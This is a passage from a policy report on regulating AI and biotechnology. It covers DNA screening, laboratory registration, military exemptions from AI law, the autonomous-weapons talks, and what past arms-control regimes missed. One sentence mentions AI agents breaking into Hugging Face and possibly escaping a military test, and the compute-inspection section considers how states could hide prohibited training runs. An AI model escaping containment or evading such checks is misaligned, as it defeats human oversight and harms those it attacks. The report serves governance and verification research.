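China then changed its law much more than the United States did after Reedley. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a crime in serious cases, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A new Biosecurity Law took effect the following month. Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026) explains that the law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk research, and they must obtain approval or file their plans. Buyers of listed equipment and biological materials must register these items so that officials can trace them.

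Since 1 May 2026, a regulation on clinical research has required researchers to complete laboratory and animal studies, then pass scientific and ethical review. The institution then has five working days to notify the national health authority. If an official calls the hospital named on an ethics form, they could quickly discover a forgery like He's. But someone willing to forge an approval might also notify no one, so the authorities would still depend on colleagues, clinics and journalists to report secret work.

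### Supplier controls or a licence for every laboratory

Controlling suppliers takes far fewer inspectors than licensing laboratories. If one inspector can make 100 visits a year, seven could visit every known DNA supplier in the world annually, while one country with 20,000 laboratories would need 200 to visit each of them. Screening DNA orders is also a small burden on honest researchers. ChinaTalk points out that ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years, and cites a British estimate that each £1 spent on screening avoids £3.50 in losses. That estimate depends heavily on the likelihood of a deliberate or accidental outbreak, which nobody knows well.

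A supplier sees only what a laboratory buys, so it cannot tell whether staff wear protective equipment or report accidents. Gronvall also notes that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch. She supports screening but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in an outbreak whatever its source.

Licensing can cover these other risks, and European countries already do some licensing. Under EU law, a laboratory must notify a national authority before it first uses a site for genetically modified microorganisms, whoever pays for the work. Low-risk work can then start straight away, but work in the two highest of the four risk classes needs the authority's consent. A separate directive requires employers to give at least 30 days' notice before first using most infectious agents. A company like Prestige Biotech would have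 broken that rule simply by starting work without giving notice.

Such a duty would not have revealed the Reedley laboratory, because its operators were unlikely to comply. But it would have given local officials a clear violation when they found the laboratory, and a list of legitimate laboratories to compare with electricity records, waste collections and deliveries. The EU directive on infectious agents applies only to employers, so it does not cover someone working alone. Germany goes further on genetic engineering, and in 2017 its authorities warned hobbyists that they could be fined up to €50,000 for experiments outside a licensed facility.

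Requiring a licence for every laboratory would be excessive. A school that extracts DNA from strawberries is not dangerous enough to justify an inspection, and a community laboratory run by volunteers might close if it had to pay for one. Regulators could start by registering laboratories that work with infectious agents or do genetic engineering above the lowest risk class, and require approval only for the most dangerous work.

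Suppliers could then help enforce the register if they had to ask for a registration number before selling higher-risk materials. Unregistered laboratories would have trouble obtaining these materials, and officials would learn of attempts to buy them without visiting every building. The requirement would have to cover sellers of microbes and laboratory animals as well as DNA companies. The United States could start by requiring all DNA suppliers to screen orders, because the bills already exist and the industry wants such a rule. It would still need registration to deal with a laboratory like the one in Reedley, and neither measure would have stopped He Jiankui, whose work depended more on a fertility clinic than on restricted materials.

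## Covering militaries

Governments deliberately exempt their armed forces from regulation, whereas small laboratories often escape it because officials do not know they exist. Yet a defence ministry can afford as many chips as a large company, and some armies run laboratories that study the most dangerous pathogens.

### The exclusions in European law

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that someone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the amended text in *Article 2 Scope*. This holds whether the user is an army or a private contractor. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties, gives the legislators' reasons. They considered international law a better place for rules on lethal force, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member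 states.

The Council of Europe's AI convention has two exclusions that matter for armed forces. States may choose whether to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence, because the Council's founding statute gives the Council no role in defence. In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) points out that other international law still applies to both, but this adds no new duty. Nick Reiners, an analyst cited in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, notes that the convention would not affect how Israel uses AI to select targets in Gaza, although Israel has signed it.

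### Models that cross between civilian and military use

Militaries often use AI that companies first built for the public. Mother Jones reports, for example, that the Pentagon has used Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran.

Suppose the French army licenses a commercial language model and builds a targeting system on it. The AI Act does not cover the targeting system, but the model's developer still has duties under the Act. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that obligations can apply to the model and the system separately. The AI Office could examine how the developer tested the model, but not how the army uses it. If the system mistook a school for a barracks, the Act would not require the army to tell the developer or the AI Office.

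The law is less clear if a company trains a general-purpose model only for armies. The Act's military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while its research exclusions mention both systems and models. A regulator could therefore argue that the Act covers the model. The company could reply that the Act does not affect member states' national security powers.

A military system that moves into civilian use, even temporarily, comes under the Act, and whoever uses it there must make sure it complies. A police force that borrowed an army's surveillance software for a month might need training data records that the army had classified. According to Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers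 collected data and trained the model. Armies could keep suitable records from the start for any system they might later release, but the Act does not require this.

If a company sells one system for both military and civilian use, the AI Act covers the system, though the army's own use of it remains exempt. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), such companies would probably need two versions, one that complies and one that does not, and building a separate version to avoid the Act is unlikely to be profitable. Separate versions will become more profitable as European defence budgets grow. Besliu names Hensoldt and Indra as companies that work on EU-funded military AI projects and also develop AI for both markets. No EU institution has the authority to track the systems after these projects end.

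The EU's Court of Justice could still narrow the AI Act's exemption. In 2020 it held that the national security exception in EU law covers only what governments do without involving private companies. If the court applied that reasoning to the Act, companies that supply intelligence agencies could lose their exemption.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

States discuss military AI in separate talks, and the longest-running ones concern lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets, without a person choosing each one. Some current weapons come close to this. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have software that takes control for the last 500 metres of flight.

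The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. By September 2026, government experts had drafted a list of elements for an agreement. American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

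The parties then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, which they hold every five years. The chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted to finish a treaty in one year. The United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text.

On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. Thoeni explained that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

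The CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. On the first day of the talks, Russia objected to the EU and campaign groups taking part as observers, which pushed much of the week's discussion into informal closed sessions. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia (HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*).

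It is hard to tell which of them is right, because under consensus a state that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it. News reports even disagree about whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France was promoting a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

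A vote would probably have produced a stronger result than consensus. A two-thirds majority of the 128 states would have been 86, and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that more than 100 states asked for new law. Supporters could now write a treaty elsewhere, as opponents of cluster munitions did in 2008. But the United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. Consensus keeps the largest weapons makers in the talks, but it also lets them weaken the text.

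### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. American officials are the source for what they agreed. In an interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in two different ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

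A general who ordered an air campaign in which drones chose their own targets would comply with the second version but break the first. Some warships already use automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly, and the first version might prohibit these too. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

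Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden was narrower, covering only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. Later officials can quote those accounts when they accuse the other side of breaking its word.

### Voluntary principles and national controls

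Other states have agreed on voluntary principles. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, and 35 endorsed a non-binding list of recommendations. According to Asia Financial, the United States and China did not, although the United States had endorsed earlier principles that about 60 countries supported. Attendees mentioned tension between the United States and Europe, and an adviser to the process said some countries were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later listed 45 endorsers, which still did not include the United States or China.

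The final text of REAIM (2026) recommends that states share information about their policies and legal reviews, but only "where consistent with national security", so a state could endorse the document and share almost nothing. Most of the other recommendations are measures that an army can take alone, such as testing AI as part of procurement, linking each system to the uses it has been tested for, keeping audit trails and reviewing whether new weapons are legal.

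Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, many countries must already determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon before they adopt it. Unlike a shell, a drone can change after this review, because a software update can alter how it selects targets. Reviewers would therefore need to look at major updates too.

Militaries can also impose rules through their contracts. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, and it applies to suppliers through procurement terms, according to Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*. Suppliers sometimes set conditions of their own. Besliu reports that Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But a ministry that dislikes such conditions can look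 for another supplier.

The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. A statute would be harder to change. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human judgement in American military AI, but Congress has not passed them (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). Congress may also find it harder to learn what suppliers are doing. According to Banner and Backbone, on 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and potentially to withhold material that the White House considers privileged.

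Oversight is more independent in biology. American rules on select agents apply to army laboratories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, enforces them. In 2019 the agency halted work with these pathogens at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, in Maryland, partly because of problems decontaminating wastewater. A government can therefore let a civilian regulator stop military research without making the details of that research public.

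### The security dilemma

A government that limits its own army also has to consider its rivals. At the A Coruña summit, Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans called this a "prisoner's dilemma", because governments want responsible limits but do not want to be more restricted than their adversaries. The table shows illustrative payoffs for two rival states that can each restrain their military AI or race ahead. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

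| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had restrained.

Now suppose the two states agree to restrain and admit inspectors. Let *d* be the chance that the inspectors catch a secret programme early enough for the other state to catch up. A cheater who is caught then gets 1 instead of 4, so cheating against an honest rival pays on average

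4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d*.

Restraint has a payoff of 3, so it is the better choice when *d* is more than one-third. No court or fine is necessary, because the cheater loses its advantage.

Inspection does not help if A is sure that B will cheat. A would then get only *d* on average by restraining, compared with 1 by racing. If A instead thinks B will comply with probability *q*, A should restrain when

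*d*(1 + 2*q*) > 1.

Good inspections can make up for a lot of distrust. With a 50 percent chance of detection, A has to think B is more likely than not to comply, but with an 80 percent chance, A only has to think B has more than a one-in-eight chance of complying.

Inspections are less useful when a state expects a decisive victory. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection has to exceed 78 percent to deter it. Trump told reporters after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. A government that believed this would need nearly perfect inspections to be deterred. Late detection would not deter it if the winner could keep its lead. And a state confident of winning might prefer an open race to mutual restraint, in which case inspections could not change its choice.

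Some limits on military AI can hold without inspections. Letting AI launch nuclear missiles would bring little military advantage and a serious risk of accidental war. If racing alone is worth less than 3, the payoff from mutual restraint, each state does best to restrain as long as it expects the other to do the same. This may be why Biden and Xi could reach an understanding about nuclear weapons without a way to verify it.

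### Why inspection threatens secrets

An inspector can count missiles without learning how they work. But a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may differ only in software from one that does not. To tell them apart, the inspector might have to read code that shows how the drone recognises targets, and an enemy could use that knowledge to fool it. The owner could also install different software after the inspector left.

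Suppose that inspections reveal secrets, which lowers each state's payoff by *s*. Honest states and cheaters both bear this loss, so it does not make cheating more attractive, but it does reduce the value of mutual restraint to 3 − *s*. A state that expects a race without the agreement will refuse to join if *s* is more than 2. More thorough inspections are more likely to detect cheating but also reveal more secrets. For some weapons, no inspection may be both thorough enough to deter cheating and discreet enough for armies to accept.

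Large computing sites are easier to check. A military site with 2,000 H100s, running all year at the usual 40 percent of peak speed, could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Even in the faster number format that some developers use, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who counted the chips could therefore rule out a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within that year, without seeing any code.

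At a site with 100,000 H100s, which could reach the threshold in about a month, an inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as count them. States could limit what the inspector saw, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them cover sensitive equipment during an inspection, but an army might use those limits to hide a prohibited training run.

### Whether the exemption is justified

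Governments have some good reasons to exempt their armed forces. Civilian AI rules are meant to prevent harm to people, which many weapons are designed to cause, so a check designed for recruitment software would make little sense for a missile. International humanitarian law already limits whom armies may attack and how. Military suppliers also have to meet procurement and certification standards that Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, described to Besliu as "de facto mandatory". If only some states obeyed a limit, those states could get the payoff of 0 in the table.

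The United States has also argued against a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the Geneva conference, it said that states can update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. Banner and Backbone found no test data in the news coverage to support the claim about civilians. The claim about faster updates is plausible, though a treaty could also leave technical details to an annex that its members update regularly.

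The reasons for exempting militaries apply better to using weapons than to developing powerful models. Humanitarian law does not cover how a defence ministry should contain an AI agent during a test or protect a model's weights from theft. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a military test, the company would have suffered the same damage. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty need not exempt armies. It binds them fully, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years.

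The military exemption can also undermine the civilian rules. Suppose a government limits the size of companies' training runs but carries out larger ones in military data centres, perhaps with engineers from the same companies. A rival country would have little reason to believe that the government had slowed AI development, or to slow down itself. A framework that tries to limit how capable AI becomes would therefore fail if it left out militaries. The exemption matters much less for rules that protect job applicants or require companies to publish safety plans.

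### Three ways to include militaries

The first option is to start with civilian rules and cover militaries later, as Trager and colleagues propose in their plan for jurisdictional certification. But a company could avoid those rules by doing the same work under a defence ministry's direct authority.

A separate arms control track would set rules for particular military uses, as the CCW talks are trying to do. Negotiators can write these rules specifically for weapons, without regulating ordinary companies. But the talks have made slow progress, and a treaty among states would still need national criminal law to cover private buyers. Mother Jones reports that Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even make autonomous weapons.

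The third option is one regime for all large computing sites, whoever owns them, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Inspectors would then not have to decide whether a project was civilian or military. The table shows how the three options apply to four cases.

| Case | Civilian rules first | Separate arms control track | All large computing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| An army trains a frontier model in its own data centre | Not covered | Covered only if a treaty limits training | Covered |
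| A company trains the model under a secret defence contract | Not covered if the state directs the work | Covered only if a treaty limits training | Covered |
| An army uses a commercial model to plan strikes | Covers the model's developer but not the army | Covered if a treaty regulates this use | Covers the training but not necessarily the strikes |
| A drone selects and attacks people by itself | Not covered | Covered if the instrument planned for 2028 binds | Not covered, because the drone runs on a small computer |

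The second and third options deal with different dangers, so a framework would need both options to cover the training of military models and their use in weapons. Civilian rules could start earlier, as long as states did not treat the military exemption as permanent.

States that refuse to let inspectors into their military data centres could begin by telling one another the location and approximate size of their largest sites. This would reveal few secrets, because intelligence services can probably find those sites already. If a state left out a site that its rival had already found, the rival would have reason to doubt the rest of the declaration.

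## How earlier regimes detected violations, and what they missed

A state that receives a rival's list of computing sites must judge whether the list is complete. Inspectors have had the same problem with reactors and chemical plants for half a century. The treaties on biological weapons, nuclear material, chemical weapons and the ozone layer dealt with it differently. Under at least three of them, a large violation went on for years before outsiders could prove it.

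### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 with no inspectorate. The chief American negotiator called it a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross 2021). A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation. Britain's 1969 draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the final text gave him no such role, according to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

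The Soviet Union was breaking the agreement before it took effect. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Soviet leaders began a second, much larger weapons programme around 1972, the year the country signed. It used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful to the military. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be civilian. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of more than 40,000 workers at 47 or more sites, but elsewhere gives a figure of 25,000 to 32,000 workers.

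The first public clue was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while the United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The two governments discussed it without result, and nobody requested a formal investigation, probably because the Soviet Union could have vetoed one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson settled the matter with a fairly simple map of where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Inspectors could have drawn that map in 1979 if the Soviet government had let them in.

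The scale of the programme became clear only through a defector. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989, according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. He described a programme ten times the size British and American intelligence had estimated. By then, the convention had been in force for more than 14 years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

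Even defectors gave an incomplete picture, because Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how Soviet leaders made their decisions. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped after three rounds. Russia's military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, so nobody outside Russia could confirm that all the weapons work had ended.

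Formal complaints have settled little. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing crop-eating insects over Cuban potato fields. Members met to hear both sides but reached no verdict. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it.

### Why the 2001 protocol failed

Members negotiated from 1995 to 2001 over a protocol that would have added inspections. Government experts had already examined 21 possible measures and concluded that no single measure could verify compliance but that some combinations could. The draft protocol combined declarations of relevant laboratories, routine visits to declared sites, and short-notice investigations of any suspected site.

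More than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported the chair's compromise text in July 2001. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that no changes could save it (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, 2001). He argued that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that the list changed constantly. In his view, states would declare an almost random selection of facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He also argued that the visits could expose biodefence work and commercial secrets.

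A rough calculation supports Mahley on routine visits. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites and inspectors visit 100 of them at random each year. A secret weapons laboratory among them has a 1 percent chance of a visit in any year and less than a 10 percent chance over a decade. In the earlier arms-race example, cheating stopped being worthwhile only when the chance of detection exceeded one-third. The inspectors would also have to recognise what they saw, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters.

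His argument is weaker against short-notice investigations, because inspectors would not choose those sites at random. A satellite image or a defector could narrow 10,000 sites to a handful. Supporters of the protocol also wanted to make a government that was considering cheating less sure of staying hidden, which is a more modest aim than catching every violation. Soviet officials would have found the story about infected meat much harder to sustain if foreign doctors had been due in Sverdlovsk within days.

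The United States also had more to lose from inspections than most countries, since it had the largest declared biodefence programme and a big pharmaceutical industry. But UNIDIR notes that several other states had also resisted strong inspections and then blamed the failure entirely on Washington. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports that in December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process, and that members suspended their review conference on its last day.

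### The current working group

Members took up verification again in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus and could not agree on a final report in December 2025. By the end of August 2026, delegates had accepted 93.5 percent of a draft, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and Iran and Russia had objected to other points. Delegates can withdraw their consent to any passage if they don't accept the whole report. The group's last scheduled session was on 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

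If members agreed to the draft, it would create bodies to advise on science and promote cooperation, and another working group to continue discussing verification, but it would not create inspectors. Until members agree on more, their main regular source of information is a set of annual forms about biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. No more than half of the members submitted these forms in any year up to 2018.

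Violations are hard to detect partly because the convention prohibits purposes instead of listing forbidden organisms. This lets it cover a virus that someone designs with AI next year, but an inspector cannot observe a purpose. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding) suggests scoring laboratories from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on each of four things an inspector can observe: risky materials, management, negligence and openness. Inspectors could then average the scores, but this could hide the most important warning. A well-run laboratory that refused all audits might score 1, 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 1.75, which suggests a generally peaceful site with some untidy procedures. A rule that any single 4 triggers an investigation would catch such a laboratory.

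### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Nuclear inspectors had much more access than anyone had under the biological convention, and they still missed Iraq's weapons programme. Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors compared Iraq's records with the uranium they could measure, and the amounts matched. About twice a year they visited Tuwaitha, a research complex near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists did secret enrichment work in other buildings in the same complex. The agency could in theory request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for an undeclared site.

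Iraq expanded its secret nuclear programme after Israel bombed one of its reactors in June 1981. The programme ran for about nine years before it was exposed, and it might have stayed hidden much longer if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to accept far more intrusive inspections. An Iraqi defector told American officials that the country was enriching uranium with giant electromagnets. In June, inspectors acting on intelligence went to a site near Fallujah and photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

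Western analysts had paid little attention to the electromagnetic method because the United States had abandoned it after the Second World War as inefficient. AI regulators could make a similar mistake if they watched only for the newest chips and ignored large clusters of older ones.

The IAEA's board responded in May 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. It made three main changes:

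- States must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, exports of such equipment, and some research that uses no nuclear material.
- Inspectors can visit any building at a nuclear site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to visit other locations to resolve a question.
- Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to a laboratory, which can measure the enrichment of a single uranium particle.

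With these powers, an inspector at Tuwaitha in 1988 could have asked to see the building next door that same afternoon. More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and a state can stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021. The new tools work best when inspectors already have some idea where to look.

### Lighter duties for states with little material

The IAEA has also long exempted small actors. Since the 1970s, a state with very little nuclear material has been able to sign a *small quantities protocol*, which suspends most of the usual inspection duties. Roughly, the state must have less than one kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, less than ten tonnes of natural uranium, and no reactor or other facility containing nuclear material.

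The original version did not require the state to report what material it had, and it suspended the IAEA's ordinary right to inspect, so the agency had trouble checking that the state qualified. In 2005 the IAEA's board changed the standard text to require states to submit an initial inventory, tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility, and accept inspections. These states still do much less paperwork than a country with nuclear power stations.

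The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Saudi Arabia kept its original protocol until the end of 2024, although it was close to finishing a research reactor. A rule for small AI developers or biology laboratories could avoid both problems by exempting them from audits but never from registration or inspection, and by ending the exemption automatically when they passed a set size.

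### Thresholds and inspections in the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, has the most detailed rules for inspecting private companies. It sorts chemicals by how useful they are as weapons and how widely industry uses them. The thresholds below are annual amounts for a plant or laboratory.

| Type of chemical | Declaration begins | Routine inspection begins |
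|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents and others with few peaceful uses | 100 grams, for research, medical or pharmaceutical work | At declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: ingredients of weapons with modest industrial use | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
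| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A university laboratory that makes 90 grams of a nerve agent in a year to test an antidote therefore does not have to declare it internationally. It would have to declare the same amount made to test army gas masks, because the exemption does not cover protective research. National law must still forbid anyone in the country from making chemical weapons in any amount.

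Negotiators set the Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds with armies in mind, which need tonnes of nerve gas to use it on a battlefield. Terrorists need far less. In 1995, two years before the treaty took effect, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with a few litres of sarin. The thresholds would be a poor model for biology, where even smaller quantities can matter.

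The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carries out about 240 routine industry inspections a year, and nearly 5,000 sites are eligible. That averages about one inspection per site every 20 years, though inspectors visit the riskier plants more often. They give two to five days' notice, compare the equipment with the company's declaration, and may take samples.

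The treaty also allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, declared or not:

1. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory.
2. The organisation's executive council has 12 hours to stop the request, which takes a three-quarters majority.
3. The inspected state cannot refuse. It receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country.
4. It must let the team into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, though it can restrict what they see.
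5. The team has 84 hours to inspect, unless both sides agree to extend it.

No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and a government with several days to empty a building might leave nothing to find, so the inspection would appear to exonerate it. The accused state could also retaliate with a request of its own. The longer governments go without using the procedure, the more hostile the first request will look. A treaty on AI could reduce this problem by requiring each large member to accept a few short-notice inspections every year, so that requesting one would not be an accusation.

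Events in 2017 and 2018 illustrate the difference between checking declared stocks and finding undeclared ones. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all 40,000 tonnes of the chemical weapons it had declared. The following March someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain then asked the OPCW to test samples from Salisbury but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. Within six weeks the tests confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but the OPCW did not say who had made it.

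The lists were also out of date. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, but members did not add the agents to Schedule 1 until after the attack. The treaty already prohibited them because it bans any toxic chemical as a weapon, but companies and laboratories had no specific duty to declare them. Lists of dangerous DNA sequences will have the same weakness if suppliers check orders only against organisms that officials have already thought of.

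### CFC-11 in the atmosphere

The best evidence of a violation of the ozone treaty came from atmospheric scientists rather than inspectors. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, and required countries to end almost all production by 2010. The treaty relies on governments to report how much they produce, while research stations around the world separately measure the gases in the air.

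CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, breaks down slowly, so scientists can estimate emissions with a simple balance:

emissions = natural loss − observed decline.

The atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the mid-2010s and lost about 2 percent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, a year. If the total fell by only 30,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have been about 70,000 tonnes. Some of these emissions came from old refrigerators and buildings, but that source should have been shrinking.

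In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, and suspected new production in eastern Asia. Stations on South Korea's Jeju Island and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. A year later, a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol traced that air backwards and found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

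This accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest with confidence, because few stations are close enough to industrial regions in other parts of the world. The stations also measured only the gas that had escaped. Foam traps much of its CFC-11 for decades, so factories had probably made considerably more than the stations detected.

Air samples could trace emissions to a province but not to a building. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, supplied some of the missing detail in July 2018, when it reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. Many foam makers were small businesses. The Montreal Protocol's technical advisers thought the gas itself could have come from tiny plants with minimal equipment, a large plant with spare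 capacity, or both. At 500 tonnes a year each, just 14 small plants could produce 7,000 tonnes. China's own inspectors found only a few illegal producers and small stocks.

Emissions then fell quickly. By 2019 eastern China was emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year, roughly its level before the increase, and global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes below their 2014–2018 average. Scientists took about five years to announce the violation and another year to locate part of it, but the same stations could then confirm that it was ending, an independent check that few other treaties have.

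### Signals from AI and biotechnology

The earlier violations came to light in different ways, and each has a rough equivalent in the two newer fields.

| What exposed it | Earlier case | Delay | Nearest equivalent in AI | Nearest equivalent in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defector | Soviet biological weapons | 14 years from the treaty's start | An engineer who reports a secret training run | A technician who reports secret experiments |
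| Inspectors with intelligence, after a war | Iraq's enrichment programme | About 9 years | A visit to an undeclared data centre | A visit to an undeclared laboratory |
| Victims | The Salisbury poisoning | Unknown | Owners of hacked computers | Patients with an unusual disease |
| A trace in the environment | CFC-11 | About 5 years | Heat and electricity use | Genetic material in wastewater |

The Soviet programme suggests that insiders may rarely expose violations. If about 30,000 people worked in it for 14 years before the first major defection, that is one major defection per 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 3,000 staff would last 140 years before anyone exposed it. AI employees are probably more likely to come forward, because Soviet scientists faced closed borders and possible execution, while an engineer in California can resign and call a journalist. An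 engineer in a military project may have much less freedom.

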